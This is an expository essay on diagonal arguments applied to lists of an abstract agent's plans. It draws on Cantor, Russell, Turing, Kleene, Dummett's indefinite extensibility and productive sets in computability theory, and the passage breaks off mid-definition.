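# Diagonal arguments against complete lists of an agent's plans

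## Plans, lists of plans and the diagonal construction

A diagonal argument is a proof that uses a list to define an item missing from that list. Georg Cantor used the method in 1891 to prove that every collection has more subcollections than members, and logicians have since applied it to truth, proof and computation. Given a list of plans that an agent might follow, one can often define another plan that differs from each listed plan in at least one place. It is less clear whether this shows that the list was merely too short, that no list of that kind could be complete, or that the phrase "all plans" doesn't refer to a fixed collection. The answer matters because a claim about everything an agent might do seems to need a settled range of plans.

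### When two plans are the same plan

A plan here is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Game theorists call such a complete rule a pure strategy. Everyday plans are less complete. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) treats a person's intentions as elements of partial plans, which help to organize activity over time without settling every detail. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's "hyperstates" are at the other extreme. *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* (Morton) describes them as consistent extensions of a person's present state of mind, with a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every possible contingency. The diagonal construction requires somewhat less than this, but each listed plan must specify an action in at least one situation reserved for it.

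Anyone who lists plans also has to decide when two descriptions give the same plan. There are three common ways to do this. One is to compare behaviour, so that two plans are the same if they give the same action in every situation, even if their descriptions differ.

One can also count plans by program, so that two different program texts are two plans even if they always lead to the same actions. This gives many more plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out that every computable function has infinitely many programs, because one can pad any program with idle steps, such as adding a number and then subtracting it.

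The remaining way to tell plans apart is by their content, meaning what the agent has in mind. Bertrand Russell's early theory of propositions is a useful model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s and Russell’s Ways Out of the Paradox*, Russell held that the proposition that John Lennon was a member of the Beatles contains Lennon himself, and that replacing Lennon with Paul McCartney makes a different proposition even though both are true. Similarly, "go right on odd days" and "go right whenever my brother's plan has me go left" may lead to the same behaviour every day, but only someone with the second plan is thinking about a brother.

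### Four plans and a fifth

Suppose an agent faces a fork in each of four situations and goes left (L) or right (R) each time. Someone lists four plans: always left; always right; left in odd-numbered situations and right in even ones; left in the first two and right in the last two.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | **L** | L | L | L |
| Plan 2 | R | **R** | R | R |
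| Plan 3 | L | R | **L** | R |
| Plan 4 | L | L | R | **R** |
| Diagonal plan | R | L | R | L |

The entries in bold run down the diagonal: plan 1 in situation 1, plan 2 in situation 2, and so on. They read L, R, L, R. Changing every letter gives a fifth plan, R, L, R, L. It differs from plan 1 in situation 1, from plan 2 in situation 2, and likewise for plans 3 and 4. It also differs from some of them in other situations (in every situation, for plan 3), but one difference from each is enough to make it a new plan. The letters have to be changed because the original diagonal, L, R, L, R, is plan 3, which is already on the list.

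A diagonal plan is a plan defined from a given list so that it differs from every plan on the list in at least one situation. In this small example, such a plan must exist because two actions in four situations allow 2⁴ = 16 behaviourally distinct plans, and a list of four leaves out twelve. The diagonal construction finds one of the twelve without any counting, by checking only four of the sixteen entries, and it works for any other list of four. An extension procedure is a fixed method that takes any list of a certain kind and returns a plan missing from it.

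Adding the diagonal plan as a fifth row does not complete the list if there is a fifth situation, because the same procedure then runs over five rows and five columns and produces a sixth plan. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, works through a similar table with three rows of zeros and ones and observes that no enlargement helps, since every new row has its own diagonal entry. But if the agent only ever meets four situations, the fifth row has no column of its own, so the procedure stops and a list can contain all sixteen plans.

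### The rule for infinite lists

With infinitely many situations the columns do not run out. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be any infinite list of plans, and number the situations in the same way. Define a plan d as follows:

in situation n, d gives the action that pₙ does *not* give in situation n.

Suppose d were on the list at place k, so that d = pₖ. By definition, d gives a different action from pₖ in situation k. This is a contradiction, so d is not on the list. If the agent has more than two actions, any rule that replaces each action with a different one works in place of the swap.

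Higuchi states the argument in the general form that the mathematician William Lawvere gave it. It concerns a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, and any rule g for changing entries. If every possible row occurs in the table, then the row that results from applying g to the diagonal occurs too, at some label a. Its entry in column a is both the diagonal entry and the changed diagonal entry, so g leaves that entry unchanged. Therefore, if g changes every entry, some row is missing. Higuchi adds that, for ordinary sets, such a table can contain every possible row only when there is exactly one possible entry. An agent that can do only one thing has only one plan, so the list of its plans is complete.

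The diagonal construction has four requirements when applied to plans. Each listed plan needs its own situation, the plan must give a definite action there, and the agent must have another action available. The fourth requirement, which is easy to overlook, is that the diagonal rule must itself count as a plan in the same sense as the listed plans. If plans are behaviours, any assignment of actions to situations counts. If plans are programs, some program must be able to carry out the rule, and if they are contents, the agent must be able to think it. A diagonal plan that meets these requirements is new whether plans are told apart by behaviour, program or content, because plans that differ in behaviour cannot share a program and presumably cannot share a content.

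A plan with two possible actions also picks out a set, the situations in which the agent goes left. Listing plans therefore amounts to listing sets of situations, and the result about plans becomes Cantor's theorem. Klement (2010), in *Russell, His Paradoxes, and Cantor’s Theorem*, draws the theorem as a chart with a column for each member of a class, a row for each subclass, and a check mark wherever the member belongs to the subclass. The diagonal subclass contains exactly the members that have no check mark where the diagonal crosses their column. The argument also works without numbering the rows. If each situation x is assigned a set f(x) of situations, then the set of all x that do not belong to f(x) is never among the sets assigned. An agent with two actions therefore always has more plans than situations, whether the situations are finite or infinite in number, when plans are distinguished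 by the behaviour they produce.

### Russell's paradox

Russell found his paradox in 1901 while examining Cantor's proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* reconstructs his reasoning. Russell believed that there is a class of everything. By Cantor's theorem, this class has more subclasses than members, yet each subclass is itself a thing and so a member. Russell therefore paired every class with itself, which should leave no class out, and looked for the class that the pairing would omit by Cantor's construction. This is R, the class of all classes that do not belong to themselves. Since R contains exactly those classes, it belongs to itself if and only if it does not.

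For any relation, logic alone rules out an item y such that a thing bears the relation to y exactly when it does not bear it to itself. If the relation is "belongs to", this rules out R, the set of all sets that do not belong to themselves. If it is "is shaved by", this rules out a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. Similarly, no plan on a list can go left in exactly those situations n in which plan n does not go left. In each case, the definition of the new item refers to the whole list that the item is missing from.

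The four-row table and Russell's class differ in what was assumed beforehand. Nobody assumed that the table was complete, so the diagonal plan is merely missing from it. In Russell's case, the list was supposed to contain everything, and the set theory of the time let any condition determine a set, so the same step yields a contradiction. Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908 removed the contradiction by letting a condition select members only from a set that one already has. From any set B one can then form R_B, the set of members of B that do not belong to themselves, and Russell's reasoning proves only that R_B is not a member of B. Likewise, a list of plans leads to a contradiction only if someone holds both that it contains every plan and that the diagonal rule is a plan.

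How finely we distinguish things also affects which paradoxes of this form we can construct. Klement describes one that Russell found for propositions. It pairs each property of propositions with the proposition that everything with that property is true. Some of these propositions lack the property they are about. For example, "all atomic propositions are true" is not atomic. If φ is the property of being such a proposition, then the proposition that all propositions with φ are true has φ just in case it does not. The argument requires a different proposition for each property. Plans distinguished by content could meet the same condition, if a plan to carry out every plan of one description is never the same as a plan to carry out every plan of another, but plans distinguished by behaviour need not meet it, because two such plans may lead to the same actions.

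*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* brings Cantor's theorem, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and several results about computation under one scheme. It treats the paradoxes as limits that one can go past only by accepting an inconsistent system. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) also includes Russell's paradox and Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth, and notes that textbooks now run the argument on decimal expansions of real numbers, though Cantor originally did not. These results concern sets, truths, proofs and programs, and game theorists have added results about strategies. Higuchi insists that each application has to identify its own table and justify its own assumptions about what the rows include. A table of plans, for example, may lack column n if that column is defined in the seemingly obvious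 way, as "the situation in which the agent is considering plan n", because a given agent may never be in that situation.

### Programs that may not stop

Suppose that plans are programs, which take the number of a situation as input and return an action. A program may fail to stop. A total plan is a program that produces an action in every situation, whereas a partial program may run forever in some situations and so give no action there. (By the usual convention the partial programs include the total ones.)

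The diagonal construction shows that no program can list all total plans, but it doesn't show this for partial programs. Suppose a program could list all total plans and work out what each does in each situation. Then another program could, in situation n, run the nth plan, wait for its action, which is bound to come, and take the other action. This program would be a total plan missing from the list, so the listing program cannot exist. A complete list of partial programs, however, can be made by writing out all program texts in order. The diagonal construction still yields a program, but that program is already on the list, say at place j. In situation j it runs itself and waits for a result that never comes, so it never takes an action and no contradiction arises.

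A third case shows why the fourth requirement above matters. The primitive recursive programs are, roughly, those in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. They always stop, and a program can list them all and compute what each does, so it can also compute the diagonal plan. But the diagonal plan is not primitive recursive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on recursive functions shows for the diagonal function in general. The list of primitive recursive plans is therefore still complete, even though it leaves out the diagonal plan.

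A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members, possibly forever and with repetitions. This is weaker than being computable, which requires a program that always stops and answers yes or no for every candidate. A set is computable exactly when both it and its complement are computably enumerable, since a program can then run both listings side by side and wait for the candidate to appear in one of them. With only one listing, a candidate that has not yet appeared may appear later or never.

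The standard example comes from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program solves it in every case. If one did, we could use it to write a new program that, given the number n, checks whether program n stops on input n, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no. The new program has its own number, p, and on input p it does the opposite of the answer it got, so the supposed solution is wrong about p. The programs that stop when given their own number are still computably enumerable, because we can run all programs on their own numbers in turn, a few steps at a time, and write down each one as it stops. The programs that never stop on their own number are not computably enumerable. If they were, we could decide whether any program stops on its own number by waiting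 to see which of the two lists it appears on.

Many questions about plans are undecidable because the halting problem is. Higuchi considers whether a program always returns zero. If zero stands for "left", this is the question of whether a plan always goes left. Given any program e and input x, one can write a plan that, in every situation, first runs e on x and then goes left if that run ends. This plan always goes left if e stops on x, and otherwise it never gives an action. A program that could decide whether an arbitrary plan always goes left would therefore decide the halting problem. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, some of which are easy to check, such as whether it contains a given character.

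### Programs that use their own code

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 states that for any computable function t from programs to programs, some program n behaves exactly as t(n) does, though their texts may differ. For example, if t adds 1 to a program's number, no number stays the same, but the theorem still guarantees that two consecutively numbered programs behave the same way.

To prove the theorem, for each x, let b(x) be the program that, on any input y, first runs program x on input x and, if this returns a number v, then runs program v on y. We can write down b(x) without running anything, so b is always defined. Now let k be the number of a program that computes t(b(x)) from x, and let n be b(k). Program n starts by running program k on k, which returns t(b(k)), or t(n). It then runs program t(n) on its own input, as the theorem requires.

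A programmer can therefore write a program as though it already had access to its own number, and the theorem supplies a finished program for which that is true. For example, some programs print their own code, and some program with number n returns x + n when given x. Similarly, a plan can find its own entry in a list of plans, or in a prediction shown to the agent, and make its action depend on that entry. This applies only to plans treated as programs, because a plan identified only by its behaviour has no code to consult.

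The logician Robert Soare has remarked that the proof is "best visualized as a diagonal argument that fails". The corresponding table already contains both the diagonal and the result of transforming it as rows. The calculation that produces a missing row in other diagonal arguments instead produces a program that behaves the same way as its transform.

### Three meanings of "unstable"

Someone who calls "all plans" an unstable phrase may have any of the following claims in mind.

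1. **Incomplete lists.** Every list of a certain kind leaves out some plan.
2. **No totality.** There is no such thing as the totality of plans, and so nothing for "all plans" to refer to.
3. **Shifting truth.** Statements about all plans change from true to false, or from false to true, as the totality grows.

When its requirements hold, the diagonal construction proves that lists of plans are incomplete, but not that there is no totality of plans. On the usual understanding, every program text either is or is not a total plan, so the total plans form a definite set even though no program can list them.

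Denying the totality requires a further premise, such as the vicious-circle principle that Russell and Alfred North Whitehead stated in *Principia Mathematica* (1910). In 1906 Russell had already traced the paradoxes to collections that keep producing new members. According to the principle, if a collection, supposing it had a total, would contain members definable only in terms of that total, then "the said collection has no total". Russell and Whitehead concluded that statements about "all propositions" are meaningless. Whether the principle applies to plans depends on whether some plans can be defined only in terms of the total, and so in part on how one tells plans apart. If one tells them apart by behaviour, the diagonal plan in the table above is "right on odd numbers, left on even ones", which does not mention the list. If one tells them apart by content, it may be "the opposite, in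 each situation, of what the listed plan does there", which an agent cannot have in mind without thinking of the list.

The statement "No plan goes right in situation 1 and left in situation 2" illustrates the claim about shifting truth. It is true of the four plans in the table and false once the diagonal plan is added. Someone who thinks there were sixteen plans all along will reply that the statement, if it was about all plans, was false from the beginning, and that only the list has grown. So the example supports the claim only for someone who already holds that the range of "all plans" has changed. Even then, some statements, such as "Every plan goes left or right in situation 1", stay true whatever further plans of this kind one adds.

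## The view that "all plans" never forms a finished whole

The strongest support for the claim that there is no totality of plans comes from an older argument about sets and numbers, which begins with Russell's 1906 account of "self-reproductive" processes and classes. For some properties, Russell wrote, we can take any class of things with the property and define a new thing that also has it. We can therefore never collect all the things with such a property into a whole, because the collection "immediately proceeds to generate a new term" of the same kind (quoted in Crispin Wright, *How did the serpent of inconsistency enter Frege's paradise?*, 2019).

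The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett took up the idea in 1963 and called such concepts indefinitely extensible. *Kinds of concepts* (2011) quotes two of his definitions. The earlier one is about descriptions. It says that any definite characterisation of the concept has a natural extension that takes in more, and that we typically formulate this extension by referring to the original characterisation. The later one, from *The Seas of Language* (1993), is about totalities. If we can form "a definite conception of a totality" of things that fall under the concept, we can use that totality to characterise a larger one whose members also fall under it. A program that lists plans is one way of characterising them, and every such program leaves out some total plan. This fits the earlier definition, but showing that the plans form no totality requires something like the later one.

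Dummett's "beautiful example" is the concept of a class that is not a member of itself. Suppose all the members of a class C fall under this concept. If C were a member of itself, it would be one of those members, and so would not be a member of itself. Therefore C is not a member of itself, so it also falls under the concept. Together, C and its members form a larger totality of classes that fall under the concept.

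Another example is the ordinals, which number the positions in a series and continue past the finite numbers: 0, 1, 2 and so on, then ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A series is well-ordered if any selection of one or more of its members has a first member, and an ordinal measures the length of such a series. Any definite collection of ordinals, together with every ordinal smaller than one of its members, forms a well-ordered series and so has a length. Adding one more item at the end gives a series whose length is an ordinal greater than any in the collection. Dummett concluded that no definite totality of ordinals includes everything we would recognise as an ordinal.

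Russell also thought it probable that, if there is no class of all the things with some property, we can construct a series of such things as long as the series of all ordinals. This matters for plans because some kinds of plan are too few to form so long a series.

### The argument for plans

The corresponding argument for plans starts from a definite list. An agent faces a fork in each of infinitely many situations. Plan 1 is always to go left, plan 2 is to go right once and then always left, plan 3 is to go right twice and then always left, and so on. Under plan n, the agent goes left in situation n, so reversing each of these choices gives the diagonal plan, which is always to go right. This plan is not on the list, but it is as much a plan as the others. We can add it at the top and move every other plan down one place. The new list is as definite as the original, and it has its own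 diagonal plan, which we can add in the same way.

| List | Diagonal plan |
|---|---|
| The original list | R R R R R R … |
| With one plan added | L R R R R R … |
| With two plans added | R L R R R R … |
| With three plans added | L L L R R R … |
| With the plans from every finite round added | L R L R L R … |

The list in the last row alternates between the added plans and the original ones, starting with the first added plan. Every plan on it eventually goes only left or only right, so the diagonal plan, which alternates between left and right forever, is not on it. The list is therefore still incomplete after infinitely many extensions, and we can put the alternating plan at the top and repeat the process.

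Someone who holds that "all plans" never forms a finished whole will say that the phrase refers to none of these lists. It also can't refer to the list we would have after making every extension. If that list is definite, there is a diagonal plan that it leaves out, and if it isn't definite, it doesn't give the phrase a definite range.

*The concept of a set* (2009) contains a closely parallel argument about predicates, which are closer to plans distinguished by their content. Given any definite collection of well-defined predicates, we can form the predicate "belongs to the collection and does not hold of itself". By Russell's reasoning, this predicate cannot belong to the collection.

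*On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence* (2026) notes that, according to Dummett, we can characterise the principle of extension precisely even though we cannot capture the totality it generates. For plans, this principle is the diagonal rule.

### What "definite" means

The argument depends on the word "definite", which Wright thinks makes Dummett's definition circular. A definite totality is presumably one that is not indefinitely extensible, so nobody could learn either term's meaning from the other. Russell's version has the same problem, because he assumed that a class is already a whole.

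Leaving out the word does not help. If every totality of sets must allow a larger one, then the concept of set fails the test, since no totality of sets is larger than the totality of all sets. If we consider only totalities that leave something out, every concept passes. For example, we can extend any fifteen of the sixteen plans for four situations by adding the sixteenth, but nobody would call these plans indefinitely extensible.

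One way to avoid the circularity is to explain "definite" independently. Wright (2018), in *How high the sky?*, mentions a proposal by Øystein Linnebo as an alternative to his own. *Definiteness in early set theory*, by Laura Crosilla and Linnebo, draws a distinction that can be used to reconstruct what Dummett meant. A condition is intensionally definite if, given any object, the condition either applies to it or does not. It is extensionally definite if, loosely speaking, someone has marked out the totality of its instances. Dummett's claim would then be that a concept can apply or fail to apply to each thing even if there is no definite totality of things it applies to. Any given program either produces an action in every situation or does not, and the dispute about plans is whether this is enough to fix a totality of total plans.

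*Kinds of concepts* makes a related point against Dummett. It calls a concept definite if every individual either definitely falls under it or definitely does not, and it identifies a concept that is both definite and indefinitely extensible. So even if the concept of a total plan were indefinitely extensible, it could still be settled for each program whether it is a total plan.

A collection can also be definite without ever being finished. *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors* (2026), a modal account that draws on the mathematician Hermann Weyl, allows a property to be extensionally definite even if its instances are never completed. Program texts may be an example. Nobody will ever finish writing them all down, but the rules of the programming language determine which texts are programs.

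### A definition relative to a kind of list

Stewart Shapiro and Wright published a different solution in 2006. They avoid the circle by defining extensibility relative to a property Π of collections, which we are free to choose. As Wright presents it, a concept P is indefinitely extensible with respect to Π if there is a function F such that, for every collection Q of Ps that has Π:

1. F(Q) is a P;
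2. F(Q) is not in Q;
3. Q ∪ {F(Q)}, which is Q with F(Q) added, also has Π.

The third condition lets us apply F again to the enlarged collection. For example, the natural numbers are indefinitely extensible with respect to being finite. F takes a finite collection of numbers to the number after the largest, and adding that number leaves the collection finite.

For plans treated as programs, let P be "total plan" and let Π be "computably enumerable". Given a collection Q of this kind, some program lists its members as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with repetitions if there are only finitely many. (Several programs may list the same plans in different orders, so we take the one with the lowest number.) Let F(Q) be the diagonal program for this list:

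F(Q)(n) = R if pₙ(n) = L, and F(Q)(n) = L if pₙ(n) = R.

Total plans meet all three conditions. As before, the diagonal program F(Q) is a total plan that is missing from the list Q. Adding F(Q) to Q keeps the collection computably enumerable, because a program can write out F(Q) first and then list Q. Total plans are therefore indefinitely extensible with respect to being computably enumerable.

This result does not lead to a contradiction. According to Wright, extensibility produces a paradox only when P as a whole has the property Π, because F then applies to the collection of all Ps and returns a P that is not among them. His clearest case is the ordinals. Together they seem to form a well-ordered series, so they should have a length, and that length would be an ordinal greater than every ordinal (the Burali-Forti paradox). We could reply that the series of all ordinals has no length,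 but Wright objects that we would then have no right to assume even that ω exists until we knew that the finite ordinals were not all the ordinals there are. Total plans avoid the paradox because the collection of all of them is not computably enumerable (no program can list them all), so F does not apply to it.

### Extensions that eventually stop

The relative definition does not require the extensions to go on without limit, so it covers natural numbers as well as ordinals. Wright therefore adds a condition. Suppose that, for some ordinal λ, λ extensions always produce a collection that no longer has Π, which the procedure cannot extend. The concept then has only bounded extensibility with respect to Π. For natural numbers, with Π as finiteness, the bound is ω, because infinitely many additions make the collection infinite. A concept is indefinitely extensible without qualification only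 if some choice of Π gives no such bound.

It is not always obvious that there is a bound. Wright illustrates this with the Berry paradox, which concerns English names for natural numbers. Let D be the list of numerals from "zero" to "nine". The expression "the smallest number not named by any expression in D of under fifteen words", shortened from Wright's, names ten and has only fourteen words. If we add it to D, call the result D₁, and replace "D" with "D₁" in the expression, the new expression names eleven. The next names twelve, and so on. It looks as though we could extend any list of such names.

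After all the finite steps, however, every natural number has a name of under fifteen words. If we apply the same expression to the combined list, it should name the smallest number without such a name, but there is no such number. The expression therefore names nothing and adds no name to the list, so the extensions stop at ω. This assumes that "D₁", "D₂" and the rest count as single English words. Wright replies that if they do not, the construction fails for another reason, because the new expression will be too long or will not be English in the required sense.

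Gödel showed that if a program can list the theorems of a consistent system that includes enough arithmetic, some true sentence of arithmetic is not among them. We can prove more by repeatedly adding such sentences as axioms. Dummett concluded that arithmetical truth is indefinitely extensible. Wright (1994) explains that this reading is attractive because, however systematically we characterise the truths of arithmetic, there seem to be others that we can informally recognise as true.

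Let A₀ be the theorems of a standard system, and form each Aₙ₊₁ by adding to Aₙ a Gödel sentence for Aₙ. If a program can list A₀, a program can also list the union of A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. This union therefore has its own Gödel sentence, and we can continue the construction past ω.

But we must stop at a countable stage, one we reach after no more steps than there are natural numbers, in any order. A stage has a Gödel sentence only if a program can list its sentences, and each stage would need a different program. There are uncountably many countable ordinals but only countably many programs, so some countable stages have no such program. Wright puts the limit at the Church–Kleene ordinal, the smallest ordinal that is not the length of any well-ordering a program can compute.

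Wright adds in *What Was Frege's Mistake?* that Tarski's definition of truth seems to give a set of all arithmetical truths, and that this set has no Gödel sentence. So anyone who thinks every set is a definite totality will reject Dummett's example.

Plans identified with programs are bounded in the same way. Suppose we start with a computably enumerable list of total plans and add diagonal plans one at a time. If we produce each new listing program from the last by a fixed method, one program can carry out all the finite steps and list the results, so the extensions can continue past ω. But each extension adds a new program, and there are only countably many programs, because each is a finite text in a finite alphabet. We therefore cannot add a different program for every countable ordinal, and the extensions must stop at some countable stage. They stop when we combine infinitely many earlier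 lists and get a collection of total plans that no program can list, since adding a single plan to a computably enumerable list leaves it computably enumerable.

Choosing a different Π or F would not remove the bound, because a limitless series of extensions would require a different program for every ordinal, and there are more ordinals than programs. The concept of a total plan is therefore not indefinitely extensible by Wright's definition.

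If we tell plans apart by behaviour, the process of adding new ones also stops, but at a later stage. If we can number the situations 1, 2, 3 and so on, the diagonal construction works on any countable list of behaviours, even one that no program can produce. The additions can continue through all the countable ordinals and stop at ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal, because the list is then no longer countable. Wright gives the same bound for real numbers.

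### What remains of the view

Dummett counted even the natural numbers as indefinitely extensible, which looks like a mistake because their extensions stop at ω. Wright explains this more charitably by suggesting that whether a series of extensions has a limit depends on which ordinals one accepts. Someone who accepts only finite ordinals does not recognise ω as a stopping point, and so must regard the natural numbers as indefinitely extensible. They must say the same about total plans, because any finite list of them can be extended. Someone who accepts countable ordinals but no uncountable ones must regard the real numbers as indefinitely extensible, along with plans distinguished by behaviour, but not plans identified with programs, whose extensions stop at a countable ordinal. Wright observes that few people today doubt that there are infinite collections, but more doubt that there are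 uncountable ones.

L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, had a similar idea. He called a set "denumerably unfinished" when every part of it that we can properly specify is countable but a fixed process always gives further elements. Van Atten (2026) argues in *On distance and proximity between Dummett and Brouwer* that Dummett's position on indefinite extensibility is closer to Brouwer's than Dummett's own account suggests.

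The view is more plausible for plans distinguished by their content, provided that a plan can be about anything. For each ordinal, there would then be a different plan to go left if someone mentions that ordinal and right otherwise. There would be at least as many plans as ordinals, so if it is indeterminate how far the ordinals go, it is also indeterminate how far the plans go.

Wright thinks Dummett had a good argument for this indeterminacy. The ordinals are supposed to continue as far as possible, but we can explain how far that is only by mentioning ordinals again, saying that for any ordinal, a series of that length is possible. If a mathematical domain is determinate only when we have a determinate concept of it, as Dummett believed, then the extent of the ordinals is indeterminate. A Platonist, who thinks the ordinals exist independently of our concepts, can accept that our concept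 is unclear but deny that the ordinals themselves are indeterminate.

The indeterminacy would affect what makes a general statement true, which is why Dummett wanted to revise classical logic for such domains. A general statement would have to be true because of the concept itself or the rule that generates the instances, rather than because each instance is true. Wright credits Linnebo with illuminating this contrast. "Every plan goes left or right in situation 1" could still be true, because it follows from what counts as a plan.

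Actual agents cannot think about every ordinal individually. If an agent needs a finite expression for anything it plans about, it can form only countably many plans in any one language, and their extensibility is again bounded. The agent might learn a richer language and express a diagonal plan that it could not express before. In *Varieties of Indefinite Extensibility*, Uzquiano defends a linguistic model of extensibility for sets. On a similar model, plans would be extensible because the agent's means of expression can grow.

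Peter Clark (1998), in *Dummett's Argument for the Indefinite Extensibility of Set and Real Number*, agrees that the universe of sets is indefinitely extensible, but doubts that this raises any issue about which sets or real numbers there are. The same doubt applies to plans. In the example above, the alternating plan was missing from every earlier list, but we did not need those lists to know that "left in odd-numbered situations, right in even ones" is a plan. An endless series of lists may show only that our method of listing plans never reaches them all.

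Clark (1995), in *Poincaré, Richard's Paradox and Indefinite Extensibility*, had earlier traced the idea to Richard's paradox and Henri Poincaré's response to it. The paradox starts with a list of all the decimals definable in finitely many words, then uses the list to define, again in finitely many words, a decimal that is not on it. Clark notes that of the notions of proof, definability, set and computability, only computability clearly escapes this kind of reasoning. It escapes because the list of partial programs already contains its own diagonal program. Clark also criticises Dummett's claim that the paradoxes show that set theory is about indefinitely extensible domains.

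According to Harding (2025), in *Paradoxes of Infinity and Beyond*, it is now commonly held in this debate that the paradoxes show the concept of set to be indefinitely extensible. Many philosophers nevertheless resist the further claim that we cannot speak of all sets. Richard Cartwright replied that certain objects can exist even if no set, or anything like a set, has them as its members. Someone who accepts this can agree that no single object contains every plan and still use "all plans" to refer to the plans themselves. Harding discusses the worry that this reply doesn't explain when a collection forms one thing and when it is a mere aggregate. The worry is serious for sets in general but less so for plans identified with programs, because standard set theory already provides a set of all program texts, and the total plans are a subset of it.

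## The view that the totality is fixed and only the lists fail

Anyone who thinks that "all plans" has a fixed range can accept these diagonal constructions. On this view, the plan missing from a list was already a plan before anyone wrote the list. The view is easy to defend for an agent that meets only a few situations, and harder to defend for plans treated as programs. For plans that can be about anything, the view depends on whether we can ever speak of absolutely everything.

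### Sixteen plans and no seventeenth

The agent with four forks has sixteen behaviourally distinct plans. Suppose we list them in alphabetical order: LLLL, LLLR, LLRL, LLRR and so on up to RRRR. The diagonal construction gives each listed plan its own situation, so the first four plans use up all four situations. Their diagonal entries are L, L, R, R, and reversing these gives the plan RRLL. This plan differs from the first four, but it is thirteenth on the list.

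The same thing happens whatever order we list the plans in. A diagonal plan for the whole list would need sixteen situations, and the agent has only four. With two actions and m situations there are 2ᵐ plans, which is more than m. The construction can cover at most m plans, so any list it covers in full is incomplete.

Suppose that a screen at each fork shows the agent a yes-or-no verdict, such as a prediction about whether it will go left. The agent can plan to go right whenever the verdict is yes and left whenever it is no. This contrary plan is not among the original sixteen, which ignore the screen. With the screen, a situation consists of a fork together with a verdict, so there are eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 plans. This totality includes both the contrary plan and the original sixteen.

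The screen added to the agent's input. An agent without a screen still has sixteen plans, and it cannot follow the contrary plan because it has no verdict to contradict. A second yes-or-no verdict would give sixteen situations and 65,536 plans, and we could go on adding verdicts forever. The phrase "all plans" is better described as incomplete than as unstable, because it depends on what the agent can observe, much as "all the exits" depends on which building someone means.

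With infinitely many situations, a defender of the fixed totality has to assume more, because no list contains every behaviour and so nobody can show that the totality exists by producing a complete list. Standard set theory provides a set of all the ways to assign actions to situations, and Cantor's theorem then compares the sizes of two fixed sets. People who doubt that uncountable collections exist will not accept this set.

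### Total plans as a productive set

Plans that are programs require less set theory, because there are only countably many program texts. But no program can list all the total plans and no others, and computability theory has a notion that describes this case exactly.

Number all programs, and let Wₑ be the set of programs that program e writes out when we use it as a listing program. A set A of programs is *productive* if there is a computable function f such that, for every e:

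if Wₑ is contained in A, then f(e) is in A but not in Wₑ.

So f is an extension procedure that works directly on listing programs. Given a program that lists only members of A, f returns a member that the list leaves out. Therefore, no such program lists all of A. If a program e did, f(e) would be a member of A missing from a complete list of A.

To show that the total plans form a productive set, let f(e) be the following program:

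in situation n, run e until it has written out n plans, run the nth of them in situation n, and take the other action.

If e writes out only finitely many plans, the new program could wait forever for the next one. We can prevent this by adding the plan "always left" to the list after every step of e's run. If e writes out only total plans, the new program is a total plan missing from the list, as in the earlier constructions. f is computable because it only assembles the text of the new program, without running anything. The diagonal construction is therefore the extension procedure for total plans. No program can list even one version of each total plan, since f(e) differs from every listed plan in behaviour as well as in text.

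In the simplest example of a productive set, the member missing from the list is the program that produces the list. The set consists of the programs that do not write out their own number. Suppose that program e writes out only the numbers of programs in this set. If e wrote out its own number, it would be listing a program outside the set, which contradicts the supposition. So e does not write out its own number, and it therefore belongs to the set but is missing from its own list.

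The truths of arithmetic also form a productive set, with Gödel's construction as the extension procedure. The logician Emil Post, who introduced the closely related notion of a creative set in 1944, concluded that mathematical thinking must remain "essentially creative" even for a "fixed, well defined body of mathematical propositions". On this reading, we can always improve our methods for finding truths, even though the set of truths is fixed.

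We can say the same about total plans. Computing f(e) picks out a text that was already among the program texts, and doesn't make that program total. Running it either produces an action in every situation or does not. A program is total if, for every situation n, there is a number s such that the program has given an action after s steps. Apart from the program, this definition refers only to natural numbers, and we can check whether a program has acted after s steps by running it. So if every statement of this form about the natural numbers is either true or false, it is settled which programs are total plans.

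Dummett did not regard the natural numbers as a definite totality, because he considered them indefinitely extensible. Even someone who does regard them as a definite totality may want a reason to think that every statement about them is true or false. In *Definite totalities and determinate truth in conceptual structuralism*, Fischer and Zicchetti (2024) investigate whether principles that express the definiteness of a totality justify using classical logic, and reconstruct the logician Solomon Feferman's position on the natural numbers.

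Another doubt arises because the usual axioms of arithmetic have unintended interpretations, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Under some of these interpretations, a program that really runs forever counts as stopping after one of these extra numbers of steps. If nothing in our use of the axioms rules these interpretations out, "total plan" may have no fixed meaning. But the same doubt would apply to the notions used in the diagonal construction, since a program is a finite text and a listing program writes each item after finitely many steps. Anyone who uses the construction to show that every list of total plans is incomplete already relies on the ordinary meaning of "finite", which is all we need to define total plans.

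### A complete list that contains its own diagonal

Partial programs do have a complete list, since a program can write out all their texts in order. *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (Kleene 1981) explains how a more exact result, Kleene's normal form theorem, applies to them. The theorem uses a fixed test T(e, x, y), which checks whether the number y encodes a complete run of program e on input x, and a fixed function U, which reads the result off such a run. To find what program e does on x, we search for the smallest y that passes the test and apply U to it. The test and U always give an answer, but the search may never end, in which case program e gives no result on x. The same formula therefore covers every partial program, with only e changing. Kleene published the theorem in 1936 for functions that have a result for every input, and dropped this restriction in 1938.

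Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on be the complete list, with actions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Define

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

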